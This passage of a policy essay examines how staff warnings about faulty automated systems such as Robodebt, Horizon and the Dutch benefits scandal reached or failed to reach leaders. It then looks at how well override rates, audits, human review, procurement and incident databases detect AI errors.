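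The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later investigated Campbell and five others whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. In its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, it found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, intentionally misled DSS officials while the proposal was being prepared. It also found that Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It found that the other four, including Campbell, did not engage in corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission had concluded that Campbell knew the proposal would mislead Cabinet and stayed silent. She denied this and called it an oversight.

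Some bad news never reached Campbell in writing. In 2015, DHS tested the manual version of the scheme on 2,600 people, and about 60% did not respond when it tried to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a brief for Campbell, but an email that November said it was "not progressing to the Secretary". The Royal Commission thought she might have preferred to hear the results in person, or that her officials were afraid to give her bad news. The Northern Daily Leader reports the commission's finding that she was repeatedly uninterested in hearing about problems, whoever raised them.

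Middle managers had no more success. In early 2017, Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at DSS, began to doubt that the scheme was legal. She asked to get outside legal advice, but her superiors refused. A more senior colleague commissioned the advice in July 2018, and a law firm sent a draft the next month. Lumley reminded her managers about it in September and December. DSS paid the firm but never had the advice finalised, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

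Lawsuits finally ended Robodebt. In February 2019, Ms Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department recalculated it within days. That September, the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that averaged tax data alone could not prove an overpayment. The advice took five weeks to reach the minister, who announced on 19 November that the department would stop raising debts based solely on averaged data. This was more than three and a half years after Taylor's first warnings and about five years after the first legal advice. Robodebt cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved.

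Johnson (2023) describes anonymous submissions to the Royal Commission from other employees who said that they and their bosses knew the debts were illegal. They withheld their names because they feared repercussions. Nobody can check anonymous accounts properly, and people may remember being more certain than they were. The Royal Commission did not assume that the staff who gave evidence were typical. But a separate inquiry into officials' conduct also found that staff had felt unable to raise risks, according to The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024).

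The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes, that managers have a process for reviewing and answering staff feedback, and that senior officials spend time in frontline jobs. Services Australia, the successor to DHS, says the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. These measures would help a manager who did not know what was happening, but would do less about one who knew and wanted the savings. Taylor could already write to a help desk.

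### The Horizon helpline

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in 1999 and 2000. Thousands of people reported problems to a helpline it had set up for the purpose. Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed, ran most of the branches and served customers themselves. The Post Office held them responsible for any shortfall in their accounts. If Horizon showed that a branch should have more cash than was in the till, the subpostmaster had little access to the data that might explain why.

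Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno, Wales, later said the branch had called the helpline 507 times in about three years, including 85 calls about Horizon and balancing the accounts. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Jo Hamilton, a subpostmistress in Hampshire, said a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled as she followed the helpline's instructions. Many subpostmasters recalled being told that nobody else had the problem.

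The helpline worker may have believed this. In 2015, the screen froze while a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. She pressed the button again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu searched its records for the same error and found 112 cases at 88 branches over five years. With about one case every two weeks across more than 11,000 branches, a helpline worker might never have taken two such calls. The Post Office or the branches had corrected most of the errors one at a time, and the pattern became visible only when Fujitsu searched its records.

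But the scattered calls explain only part of what happened. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained what Williams called the "fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate. Prosecutors relied on that data, and about 1,000 people were convicted. The inquiry also heard that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

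The law made it harder for subpostmasters to prove that they were right. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. *Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Bates and 554 others later sued the Post Office, and in December 2019, nineteen years after Bates first reported a problem, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls.

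### Reports that never arrived and reports that leaders rejected

| | Allegheny | MiDAS | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What staff noticed | Families whose risk did not match the score | Probably little, as the software decided many cases alone | Evidence that a person owed nothing | Shortfalls they could not explain |
| Whom they told | A supervisor, when closing a mandatory call | Unclear | Supervisor, help desk, directors, head of department | The helpline |
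| What came back | A decision on that call | Unclear | An assurance that nothing had changed | Instructions, and often a demand for the money |
| How the failure became known | The county disclosed it | Appeals, a lawsuit and the state's own review | Press coverage, then lawsuits | Press coverage, then a lawsuit |
| How long it took | Unclear; the study covers 17 months of use | 22 months from launch | More than three and a half years from Taylor's first warning | 19 years from Bates's first report |

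In Allegheny, nobody with authority over the tool seems to have received a report of the fault from the hotline workers. The same may be true of MiDAS. Taylor's report reached the head of her department, who did nothing useful with it. Horizon fits both patterns, because most calls got no further than the helpline, while some people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about particular bugs.

In one clear case, managers at the Dutch tax authority received an internal warning and rejected it. The authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, one of its lawyers, reviewed its treatment of about 300 parents who used the same childminding agency. In a memo to the managers responsible for benefits, she concluded that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate these parents. The managers did not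 follow her advice. The national ombudsman recommended compensation for the same group that August. Parliament did not receive the memo until October 2020, and the government resigned over the scandal three months later. In December 2024, Palmen became the minister responsible for compensating the families.

Discussions of AI often cite the Dutch case because the tax authority also used a self-learning model to choose which benefit applications to check. Amnesty International criticised the model in 2021 for using nationality as a risk factor. But Palmen's memo was about how officials had treated the parents, so it is evidence of what happens to an internal warning, not of whether staff can spot a faulty model.

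The two kinds of case need different remedies. The fault in Allegheny's system might have been found sooner if staff had had a way to report suspicious scores and someone had compared the reports. That would not have helped Palmen or Taylor, whose clear accounts had already reached the right people. They needed someone who had the power to stop the system and did not depend on its success. Australia's Ombudsman was independent of the scheme, but he could only investigate and make recommendations. DSS also withheld the 2014 legal advice when he first asked for it and then gave him a false explanation.

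Leaders may have rejected some reports partly for financial reasons. The Australian government had budgeted for A$4.8 billion in savings from Robodebt, Michigan's agency collected penalties, and the Post Office recovered shortfalls from its subpostmasters. Allegheny County, which gained nothing from a wrong score, disclosed the fault voluntarily. Four cases are too few to establish this, and the Allegheny fault was also the least embarrassing to admit.

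These cases cannot show how often public agencies ignore their staff, because inquiries and lawsuits follow the worst failures. An agency that fixes a system after the first complaint rarely faces either, so there may be many such agencies that nobody has written about.

### What carries over to AI systems

Robodebt continued for reasons that had little to do with the technology. The Royal Commission found that officials were under pressure to deliver savings, and that Campbell and her minister wanted to protect their reputations. Leaders who have promised savings from an AI system can face the same pressure. Workers who dispute an AI system's output could also end up in the same position as the Horizon subpostmasters, because they usually have less access to the system's data than the organisation that runs it.

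Taylor's way of proving that Robodebt was flawed is less likely to work for AI risk models. Robodebt used the same calculation for everyone, so Taylor needed only one payslip and some arithmetic to show that the method could produce a false debt. A risk model is expected to be wrong some of the time. If a caseworker shows that it gave a safe family a high score, its developer can reply, perhaps correctly, that some safe families will always get high scores. The caseworker would need many cases to show that the model performed worse than it should, or worse for a particular group. Leaders therefore have a better excuse for dismissing a single report about an AI system than Campbell had for dismissing Taylor's.

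Horizon is closer to AI in this respect. Its bugs appeared only under certain conditions and most transactions were correct, so a subpostmaster who tried to repeat an error might fail. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, and a vendor may update the model before anyone investigates. But a deployer that has kept the inputs and the model version can rerun thousands of old cases to look for the same failure. Fujitsu did a similar search after the Dalmellington report, and could have done it years earlier if anyone had asked.

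Showing that an agency broke the law is also easier than showing that a model performs badly. Robodebt ended after legal advice that averaging could not establish a debt, even if it was accurate on average. A child-welfare score that only advises a worker may be lawful and still be wrong far too often. Courts eventually forced change in Michigan, Australia and Britain, but staff who doubt such a score may have no similar case to bring.

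### Who corrects the errors in US agencies

Frontline workers in US agencies often have to correct the errors of more recent AI tools. *AI and Government Workers* (2025), by Samantha Shorey for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, describes this problem in state and local government. The report draws on news stories, research and private discussions, so it does not measure how many errors workers correct or how long that takes them.

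In one of its examples, which is older than generative AI, Indiana stopped having experienced caseworkers interview people applying for food assistance or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Applicants used online forms and a call centre instead. The new call-centre staff lacked the experience to judge complicated cases, and paperwork piled up. Denials rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left, so the people who best understood what had gone wrong were no longer there to report it.

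Chatbots can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Public employees usually talk to people after the chatbot has failed to help them, so they hear about its mistakes from frustrated callers. An agency could learn a lot by recording what the chatbot told those callers. In New York City, however, it was journalists who revealed that the city's chatbot was giving illegal advice. When they tested it, it said that an employer could take a share of workers' tips.

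Staff cannot always see the errors they are supposed to catch. An employee who uses AI to translate a letter into a language they don't speak cannot tell whether the translation is right. Nevada was developing a tool to help with a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals. It would summarise the evidence and recommend a decision for a person to approve. A state official described it as "somewhat of a training tool as well" because it would find relevant laws that staff might not know. Reviewers who learn the law from the tool will struggle to notice when it gets the law wrong.

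City guidelines nevertheless tell employees to check AI output for accuracy and fairness. The Roosevelt Institute's report cites the researcher Ben Green, who argues that such rules shift responsibility for the technology from the companies that build it and the agencies that use it to workers. An employee who misses an error has broken a rule, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about it.

Two other arrangements in the report rely less on individual employees. In 2025, Pennsylvania's governor and a union representing benefits and social services staff announced a group to evaluate AI from the workers' point of view. San José, California, requires technology companies to give the city performance figures as part of their contracts. The public learned from this that an early gunshot detector there was right only about half the time, without frontline staff having to prove that the system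 was wrong.

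## What do override rates, audits and human review fail to detect?

Leaders can't watch every decision, so they rely on checks. They require performance figures from vendors, as San José does, count how often staff override a system, test its accuracy, have people review its output, vet it before buying it, and read about failures elsewhere. All of these checks can give reassuring results while a system is failing.

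### Two units with the same override rate

The *override rate* is the share of a system's recommendations that staff override. Imagine two units that each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Staff in each unit override 100.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate on the dashboard | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations that staff overrode | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff followed | 10 | 90 |
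| Correct recommendations that staff overrode | 10 | 90 |

Unit A's staff catch 90 of the 100 errors, while Unit B's staff catch 10, the same number they would catch on average by overriding recommendations at random. If overriding a correct recommendation always leads to a wrong decision, Unit A makes 20 wrong decisions and Unit B makes 180. Unit B would have made 100 by following the system every time. Leaders can see from the override rate, as from call handling time, that staff did something, but not whether they were right to do it.

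*Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how companies use AI, pairs the override rate with *override accuracy*, which would be 90% for Unit A and 10% for Unit B. To calculate it, an organisation has to match each recommendation with what the worker did afterwards, and many systems don't record that link. Override accuracy can also mislead. In a third unit, staff might override only 10 wrong recommendations and no correct ones. Their override accuracy would be 100%, even though they let 90 errors through.

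In experiments, researchers get around this by asking people for their own decision before showing them the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates how often people who had disagreed with the AI switched to its advice, separately for correct and incorrect advice. A workplace seldom has either the person's first decision or the correct answer. In Allegheny County, researchers could tell which of the hotline workers' overrides involved faulty scores only because they had recalculated the scores.

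Leaders could learn more from the recommendations that staff followed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of them for *rubber-stamping* (approving output without really checking it) and asking staff for a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree. In the example, each unit followed 900 recommendations. An auditor who checked 50 from each unit would find about five errors in Unit B and usually none or one in Unit A. The audit would still miss workarounds, because a worker who accepts a recommendation on the screen and then does something else appears to have agreed.

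### Correct answers that experts dispute

The auditor also has to know which recommendations were wrong, and so does anyone who tests a system's accuracy. Developers measure accuracy by comparing the system's output with *ground truth*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* explains that this is the set of supposedly correct answers that developers also use to train the system. In medicine, these answers, or *labels*, often come from experts' opinions.

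*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) followed 23 managers at a large US hospital for 11 months in 2019 as the hospital chose AI tools. The managers picked five tools with impressive published scores and tried them on the hospital's own scans. All five did worse than the managers had expected.

| Tool | Published score | A problem the managers found | What happened next |
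|---|---|---|---|
| Child's bone age | 99% | Experts use several standards and often disagree | The hospital explored it further |
| Brain tumour outlines | 79% to 91% | Experts have no single agreed way to draw a tumour's edge | The hospital explored it further |
| Chest X-ray triage | 85% to 97% | Experts often interpret the same X-ray differently | The hospital explored it further |
| Mammograms | 93% | Radiologists in the tool's study did not look at earlier images | Its future was unclear |
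| Breast ultrasound | 88% | The tool used two cropped images and ignored other clinical information | Its future was unclear |

Most of these scores are AUCs, the measure that Epic and its critics used for the sepsis model. They measure how well the tool's output matched the labels, not how often it was right about the patient.

The mammogram tool scored 11 points higher than radiologists. Its developers had the radiologists look only at the current image, as the tool did, to make the comparison fair. At work, radiologists also compare it with the patient's earlier images, and the profession regards skipping this as malpractice. One manager said the study was "not even close to real practice". The tool's advantage may not hold in ordinary work, where radiologists can use those earlier images.

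Experts also make mistakes. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that found diagnostic errors in 10% to 20% of cases. Suppose experts' labels for a yes-or-no diagnosis are right 85% of the time, and a tool matches those labels in 95% of cases. The vendor could advertise 95% accuracy, but the tool would be right 90% of the time if the label is wrong in every case where they differ, and only 80% of the time if the label is right in all those cases.

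The hospital's own trials had a similar weakness. It compared the brain tumour tool's outlines with those of one senior specialist, but when the managers projected one of the specialist's outlines on a screen, they found fault with that too. The disappointing trial therefore doesn't prove that the tool was bad. Better evidence often exists, such as a biopsy or a long follow-up for breast cancer, but it takes time to collect. One manager said it would take at least a year to find out whether a negative result was wrong.

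The managers were sometimes open to a tool whose accuracy was uncertain. The chest tool would only change the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so they could accept some false alarms as long as it didn't miss urgent cases. They thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that even a flawed tool might do better.

This evidence comes from one hospital, and the tools are now seven years old. Most of the managers were also practising radiologists, which probably helped them notice what the labels left out. An executive without that experience would have had little besides the published scores to judge the tools by.

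### Can people do the reviewing?

If accuracy scores are unreliable, a leader can have a person check each output. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that this is becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies from around the world. These policies allow an agency to use an imperfect algorithm on the assumption that a person will catch its mistakes. Green cites evidence that people do this badly, following wrong recommendations and overriding correct ones. If he is right, the policies make a faulty algorithm look acceptable without making it safer. He also argues that they shift responsibility onto workers.

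Green discusses some official guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping. That test could not distinguish Unit A from Unit B, because both agree with the system 90% of the time.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

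Later research supports much of his argument. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. People may still do better with AI than without it. If a person is right 70% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 85%, the AI has helped the person, but the person's review has added errors to the AI's work.

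*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, where a reviewer should be most useful. The AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. One form of AI help made people much more accurate on the questions the AI got right but made no meaningful difference on the ones it got wrong. People who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more often than not.

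Other results are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked the requirements for default judgments (rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit). With an AI assistant, they relied on some of its mistakes but caught most, and its correct advice helped them more than its errors hurt.

The way a system presents its advice also affects how much people rely on it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that people relied too heavily on an AI when they saw its full output without a confidence score. Showing them two contrasting outputs seemed to reduce this overreliance. Improvements may not last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits.

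Green is therefore right that requiring human review doesn't ensure that errors get caught, but the research does not show that reviewers are useless. How many errors they catch depends on the task, the reviewer and the screen. *READY or Not* proposes that organisations measure how often the review succeeds or, if they can't, openly state the rate they are assuming. A leader could measure it by giving reviewers old cases with known errors and counting how many of the errors they find.

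### Several layers of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept many of Green's points, including his warning that reviewers can create an illusion of control. They respond by sharing the work among several people, because one reviewer can't see everything. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields. It has at least three layers:

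- **Real-time oversight.** Someone checks individual outputs and can override them before they cause harm.
- **Systemic oversight.** Someone, often a developer, watches results across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system.
- **Compliance oversight.** Someone checks whether the system and the organisation are meeting their legal and contractual duties.

People in each layer monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor again to see what changed. They also pass information to the other layers, especially about problems they can't fix themselves.

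One example is a system that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. It first transcribes what they say, and the transcription is worse when the sound is poor, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. A hiring manager gets a warning about a bad recording and can ignore the score. A technician can see whether scores are falling for a particular group, and a compliance officer decides whether the difference is unfair. Either of them can stop the scoring, and all three share what they find with each other.

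This answers part of Green's objection. The hiring manager doesn't have to detect discrimination from individual interviews, because detecting it is the technician's job. But the researchers have not tested whether the arrangement reduces harm. They and their colleagues filled in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, which showed that people could use it to plan oversight. Filling it in for hiring revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. With more layers, people also have to pass on messages more often. Green's demand for evidence applies to this framework as much as to a single reviewer.

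The framework also lists what an overseer needs: the right information, the ability to notice and interpret it, and the authority and practical means to act. Productivity targets can undermine all of this if they reward staff for accepting output quickly. A hospital or agency could satisfy a rule on human review by naming an overseer who has none of these things.

### Purchases that skip the review

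Buyers have the most power over a vendor before they sign a contract. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 about how their cities bought AI. In a full review, a city sets out its requirements, several employees score the vendors' proposals, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner.

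Many AI tools never go through this process. Cities usually let staff buy cheap products with a government purchasing card, on the assumption that expensive projects are riskier. One city's trial of generative AI cost $5. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that might have exposed residents' information to its vendor. The head of IT there said his department had little control over cheap purchases and often found out about them only afterwards. Price is a poor guide to an AI tool's risk, since a free chatbot can give dangerous advice as easily as an expensive one.

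Even a full review can miss important problems. Cities had designed their questions for ordinary software, which they assumed would do what its programmers intended. When one team bought a chatbot, the possibility that it would give false information was "not part of the conversation". Cities that asked better questions often got no answer. Vendors refused to share their training data or their systems' accuracy for different demographic groups, often saying that the information was proprietary. Some employees who received performance figures did not know what counted as a good result.

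Cities had to sign a contract before they could use the system, and a review before purchase cannot reveal failures that depend on how staff later use the tool. Several employees regretted the contract terms once harms appeared. One city that was struggling to get help from a vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. Vendors often provided no evaluation after the system was in use. Some cities then developed their own measures, while other employees thought evaluation was the vendor's job.

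Reviews did stop some bad purchases. In a city that required an AI review, an IT director turned down a product because its vendor would not disclose basic performance information. Elsewhere, reviewers raised concerns but had no power to block the purchase.

Most of the cities were large. Some were only beginning to change their rules, so their practices may have improved since. The interviewees worked mainly in technology, innovation and procurement, so the study does not show what frontline workers who used these products knew about their failures.

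### Incidents that reach the news

Leaders can also learn from other organisations' failures. Many are easy to find in the AI Incident Database, which includes Adam Hart's near miss. Anyone can submit an incident, but editors ask for sources, which are mostly news reports. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used the database to study why AI fails at work.

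The abstract mentions 1,524 incident reports, but the paper starts with 1,256 incidents and 6,163 news items. Of these incidents, 286 happened at work, and the researchers matched 214 of them with tasks in their survey. In the survey, 202 workers and 197 developers rated how an AI system should behave in 171 tasks. They chose between opposite traits in 12 pairs, such as practical or imaginative, and fast or explainable.

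The researchers then used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to identify the tasks in the news reports and judge whether the AI had shown a trait opposite to the one workers wanted. They also used it to judge whether each incident would still have happened if the AI had shown the preferred trait. From these judgments, they concluded that mismatched traits caused 83% of the 214 incidents. In law, for example, workers wanted practical AI, and many incidents involved "imaginative" systems that invented court cases.

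The 83% figure is less striking than it sounds. The most common mismatch, in 59% of the affected tasks, was that workers wanted the AI to be "precise" but it was "basic". Workers nearly always want precise answers, so this mismatch may mean little more than that the AI got something wrong.

The second main finding, that developers may be responsible for 74% of the mismatches, is weaker still. (The paper's counts, 293 out of 378, give 78%.) The researchers held developers responsible when the developers in the survey preferred the trait that workers did not want. But the surveyed developers did not build the systems in the news, and those who did may have had other preferences or followed orders.

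Two researchers checked GPT-5's work on samples of 100 incidents and agreed with it closely. Their final scores on *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, were between 0.85 and 0.97. However, for two of the three steps, they rewrote the instructions after seeing GPT-5's mistakes and retested them on the same 100 incidents, which probably inflated the scores. For the tasks and traits, they judged answers GPT-5 had already given, and people who review answers this way may accept wrong ones too readily.

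No coding method can recover incidents that are missing from the database. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues say the database mostly covers newsworthy harms in the United States and may miss workers' everyday experiences. A call-centre assistant that splits a phone number in two, for example, is unlikely to make the news. Suppose one failure happens 10,000 times and is reported once, while another happens ten times and is reported every time. The database would contain ten times as many cases of the rarer failure.

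This also makes it risky to infer that a problem is rare. Excessive politeness accounted for only 0.4% of the affected tasks, but the researchers warn that such failures may take time to appear or may not interest journalists. Leaders can use the database to learn what can go wrong, but they can't calculate a failure rate from it because it doesn't record how often people use each system.

### What only the totals show

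Workers also miss some failures that are visible only to someone who can look across many cases. One is *drift*, a gradual change in a system's performance, for example because its users or their circumstances have changed. If a worker gets 20 recommendations a week and the share of wrong ones rises from 10% to 15%, the worker will see about three errors a week instead of two, a difference few people would notice. Across 500 such workers, the weekly total would rise from about 1,000 errors to 1,500.

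Unequal error rates are just as hard for one worker to see. If a tool wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants from one group and 10% from another, a worker who handles 20 from each group in a year will see about one wrong rejection in the first group and two in the second, which could easily be chance. Across 50 such workers, the totals would be about 50 and 100, a difference very unlikely to be chance. This is why Gaube and colleagues assign the comparison of groups to the technician rather than the hiring manager.

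The totals are reliable only if the labels are accurate. If the experts who labelled the data underrated the second group in the same way as the tool, the tool's wrong rejections would count as correct and the two error rates might look equal. Totals also rarely show what caused a problem. The technician may see that scores are falling for applicants whose first language is not English, but the hiring manager who played the recordings may know that the transcripts were wrong.

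## Do workers' failure reports reach the people who can act?

A hiring manager who knows why the transcripts were wrong can help the technician only by telling someone. Five steps have to happen before a worker's knowledge can change an AI system. Someone has to notice the failure, attribute it to the AI and report it. Someone else has to pass the report to a person with authority over the system, and that person has to act.

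As an invented example, suppose that a hospital's AI system produces 1,000 failures in a month.

| Step | Share that gets through (invented) | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the failure | 60% | 600 |
| They attribute it to the AI | 50% | 300 |
| They report it | 30% | 90 |
| Someone passes the report on to a person with authority | 50% | 45 |

Leaders hear about 45 of the 1,000 failures, or 4.5%, and they still have to act on them.

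Whether 45 reports are enough depends on how many of the 1,000 failures share a cause. If they all do, 45 reports should reveal it. But if a fault occurs only 20 times a month, leaders have about a 60% chance (1 − 0.955²⁰) of receiving even one report about it, and one report is weak evidence.

The reports can also mislead leaders about which failures are common. Suppose 600 of the failures are false alarms, of which staff notice 560, and the other 400 are omissions from AI-written notes, of which they notice 40. If noticed failures of both kinds are equally likely to get through the later steps, leaders receive 42 reports of false alarms and three of omissions. They would probably conclude that omissions were rare, even though omissions made up 40% of the failures.

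Nobody seems to have measured all of these shares for a real AI system. The available figures mostly come from research on patient harm in general.

### Harm that hospitals did not record

The best figures on missing reports come from the inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). Its investigators reviewed the medical records of a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65, and looked for harm caused by medical care. They then asked each hospital whether it had a record of the event.

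HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) covered patients discharged in October 2008. Staff reported 40 of 293 harm events (14%), although all 189 hospitals had a reporting system. They reported only two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability.

The office repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals answered questions about 266 events. They had captured 94 of these, or 35%, and missed 49%. HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%. The hospitals answered in 2023, about five years after the events, which may explain some of the uncertainty.

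The apparent fall in the share of missed events, from 86% to 49%, doesn't show whether staff had become more willing to report, though HHS OIG suggests that hospitals have improved. The 2012 figure was based only on incident reporting systems, while the later one also included other ways of detecting harm. Fierce Healthcare reports that reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. A hospital could capture an event in either of these ways without any nurse or doctor reporting it.

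Both studies cover all kinds of harm, including infections and bleeding, and neither examined AI, so they are only a proxy for AI failures. Staff might report AI failures less often than other events, because many AI failures cause no harm and a near miss may leave no trace in the patient's record. They might instead report them more often if they are wary of a new tool. Less frequent reporting seems more likely for failures that staff can fix in seconds, but no study has compared the two possibilities.

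### Noticing the failure

The only survey figures on AI come from ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates patient safety problems. In 2026, it published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Of these, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

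These are percentages of respondents, so they can't show what share of failures anyone noticed. Most respondents also had jobs in which they would learn of many failures only if someone told them. A respondent who had seen no wrong output might work at a hospital where the AI is accurate, or at one where staff don't report its mistakes. ECRI also had a reason to emphasise the uncertainty, because it published the survey while asking hospitals to send reports to its own network. Even so, it is striking that about a third of people in such jobs did not know whether they had seen an AI error.

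How easily a worker notices a failure depends partly on whether it interrupts the work. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) watched 26 nurses at nine US hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures. They classed 166 as *problems*, where something a nurse needed was missing or something was in the way. The other 28 were *errors*, tasks that someone did wrongly or did not need to do. Nurses noticed the problems because they could not carry on without dealing with them. People are unaware of their own errors while making them, so the researchers, who saw the work from the nurses' point of view, probably missed some errors too.

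AI failures also differ in whether they interrupt work. When the Thai eye-screening system rejected photographs, nurses couldn't finish the screening, but a sentence missing from an AI-written note doesn't stop anybody. Note-taking tools, whose mistakes are among the hardest to see, were the AI tools that ECRI's respondents encountered most often (37%).

Staff can also see a failure and regard it as normal. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* says that, according to hospitals in the 2025 report, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they were known complications or side effects. In the 2012 study, staff had reported every patient fall but only one of 17 catheter-related events. Hospitals pay a lot of attention to falls, while staff may come to expect infections from catheters. A nurse who answers many false sepsis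 alerts may similarly come to see them as normal for the tool.

### Attributing it to the AI

A worker who notices that something went wrong still has to connect it with the AI. That is difficult when the software doesn't mention AI or when there is another plausible explanation. Suppose an AI-written note leaves out a patient's drug allergy, and a doctor on the next shift prescribes the drug. The allergic reaction looks like the doctor's mistake, and a report about it might not mention the note.

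A patient's illness can also hide the cause of an event. Hospitals said that 20% of the missed events in the 2025 report were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a 2024 research protocol, lists reasons why staff under-report problems with medical devices, including not connecting harm with a device, not knowing how to report problems, and working in a culture where people don't report them.

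I­t is unclear how many of the AI failures that workers notice they also attribute to the AI. The closest evidence comes from reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and keeps a public database of problems with them. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices that use AI or machine learning. Many lacked basic facts:

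| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

An investigator who doesn't know where a device was used can't check whether it works badly for that hospital's patients. Manufacturers sometimes tried and failed to get the missing information. In one case, the maker of a blood glucose monitor noted that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

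Even a complete report may not show whether the AI was at fault. The FDA's form sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Two of the 943 reports concerned deaths, and the text of both indicated that the device was not the cause. Babic and colleagues point out that a device may not have caused the death of a patient using it, and that even if it did, its AI may not have been at fault. The three categories also have no obvious place for drift, or for a model that works badly for one group.

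More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, and most were about the glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes. These counts don't show that those two products were the worst, because the FDA's database, like the AI Incident Database, has no figures on use, and the two makers may have been more diligent about reporting. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of adverse events for only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. The other devices may have worked well, or they may have had problems that nobody traced to them.

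Later reports are often short. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* analysed 1,841 reports on AI devices filed up to July 2025. The reports averaged about 120 words, and the shortest had four. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper from September 2026, concludes that counts of such reports often cannot separate the AI's contribution from everything else that happened.

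The FDA database also leaves out much of the AI that hospital staff use, including note-taking tools, which don't count as medical devices.

### Reporting it

Nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study mostly dealt with problems without telling anyone who could prevent the next one. For 93% of the problems, they got what they needed and continued the patient's care, which Tucker and Edmondson call *first-order problem solving*. In *second-order problem solving*, the worker also does something about the cause. The researchers counted any attempt to draw attention to the problem as second-order, even a single phone call, but found it in only about 12 of the 166 problems (7%).

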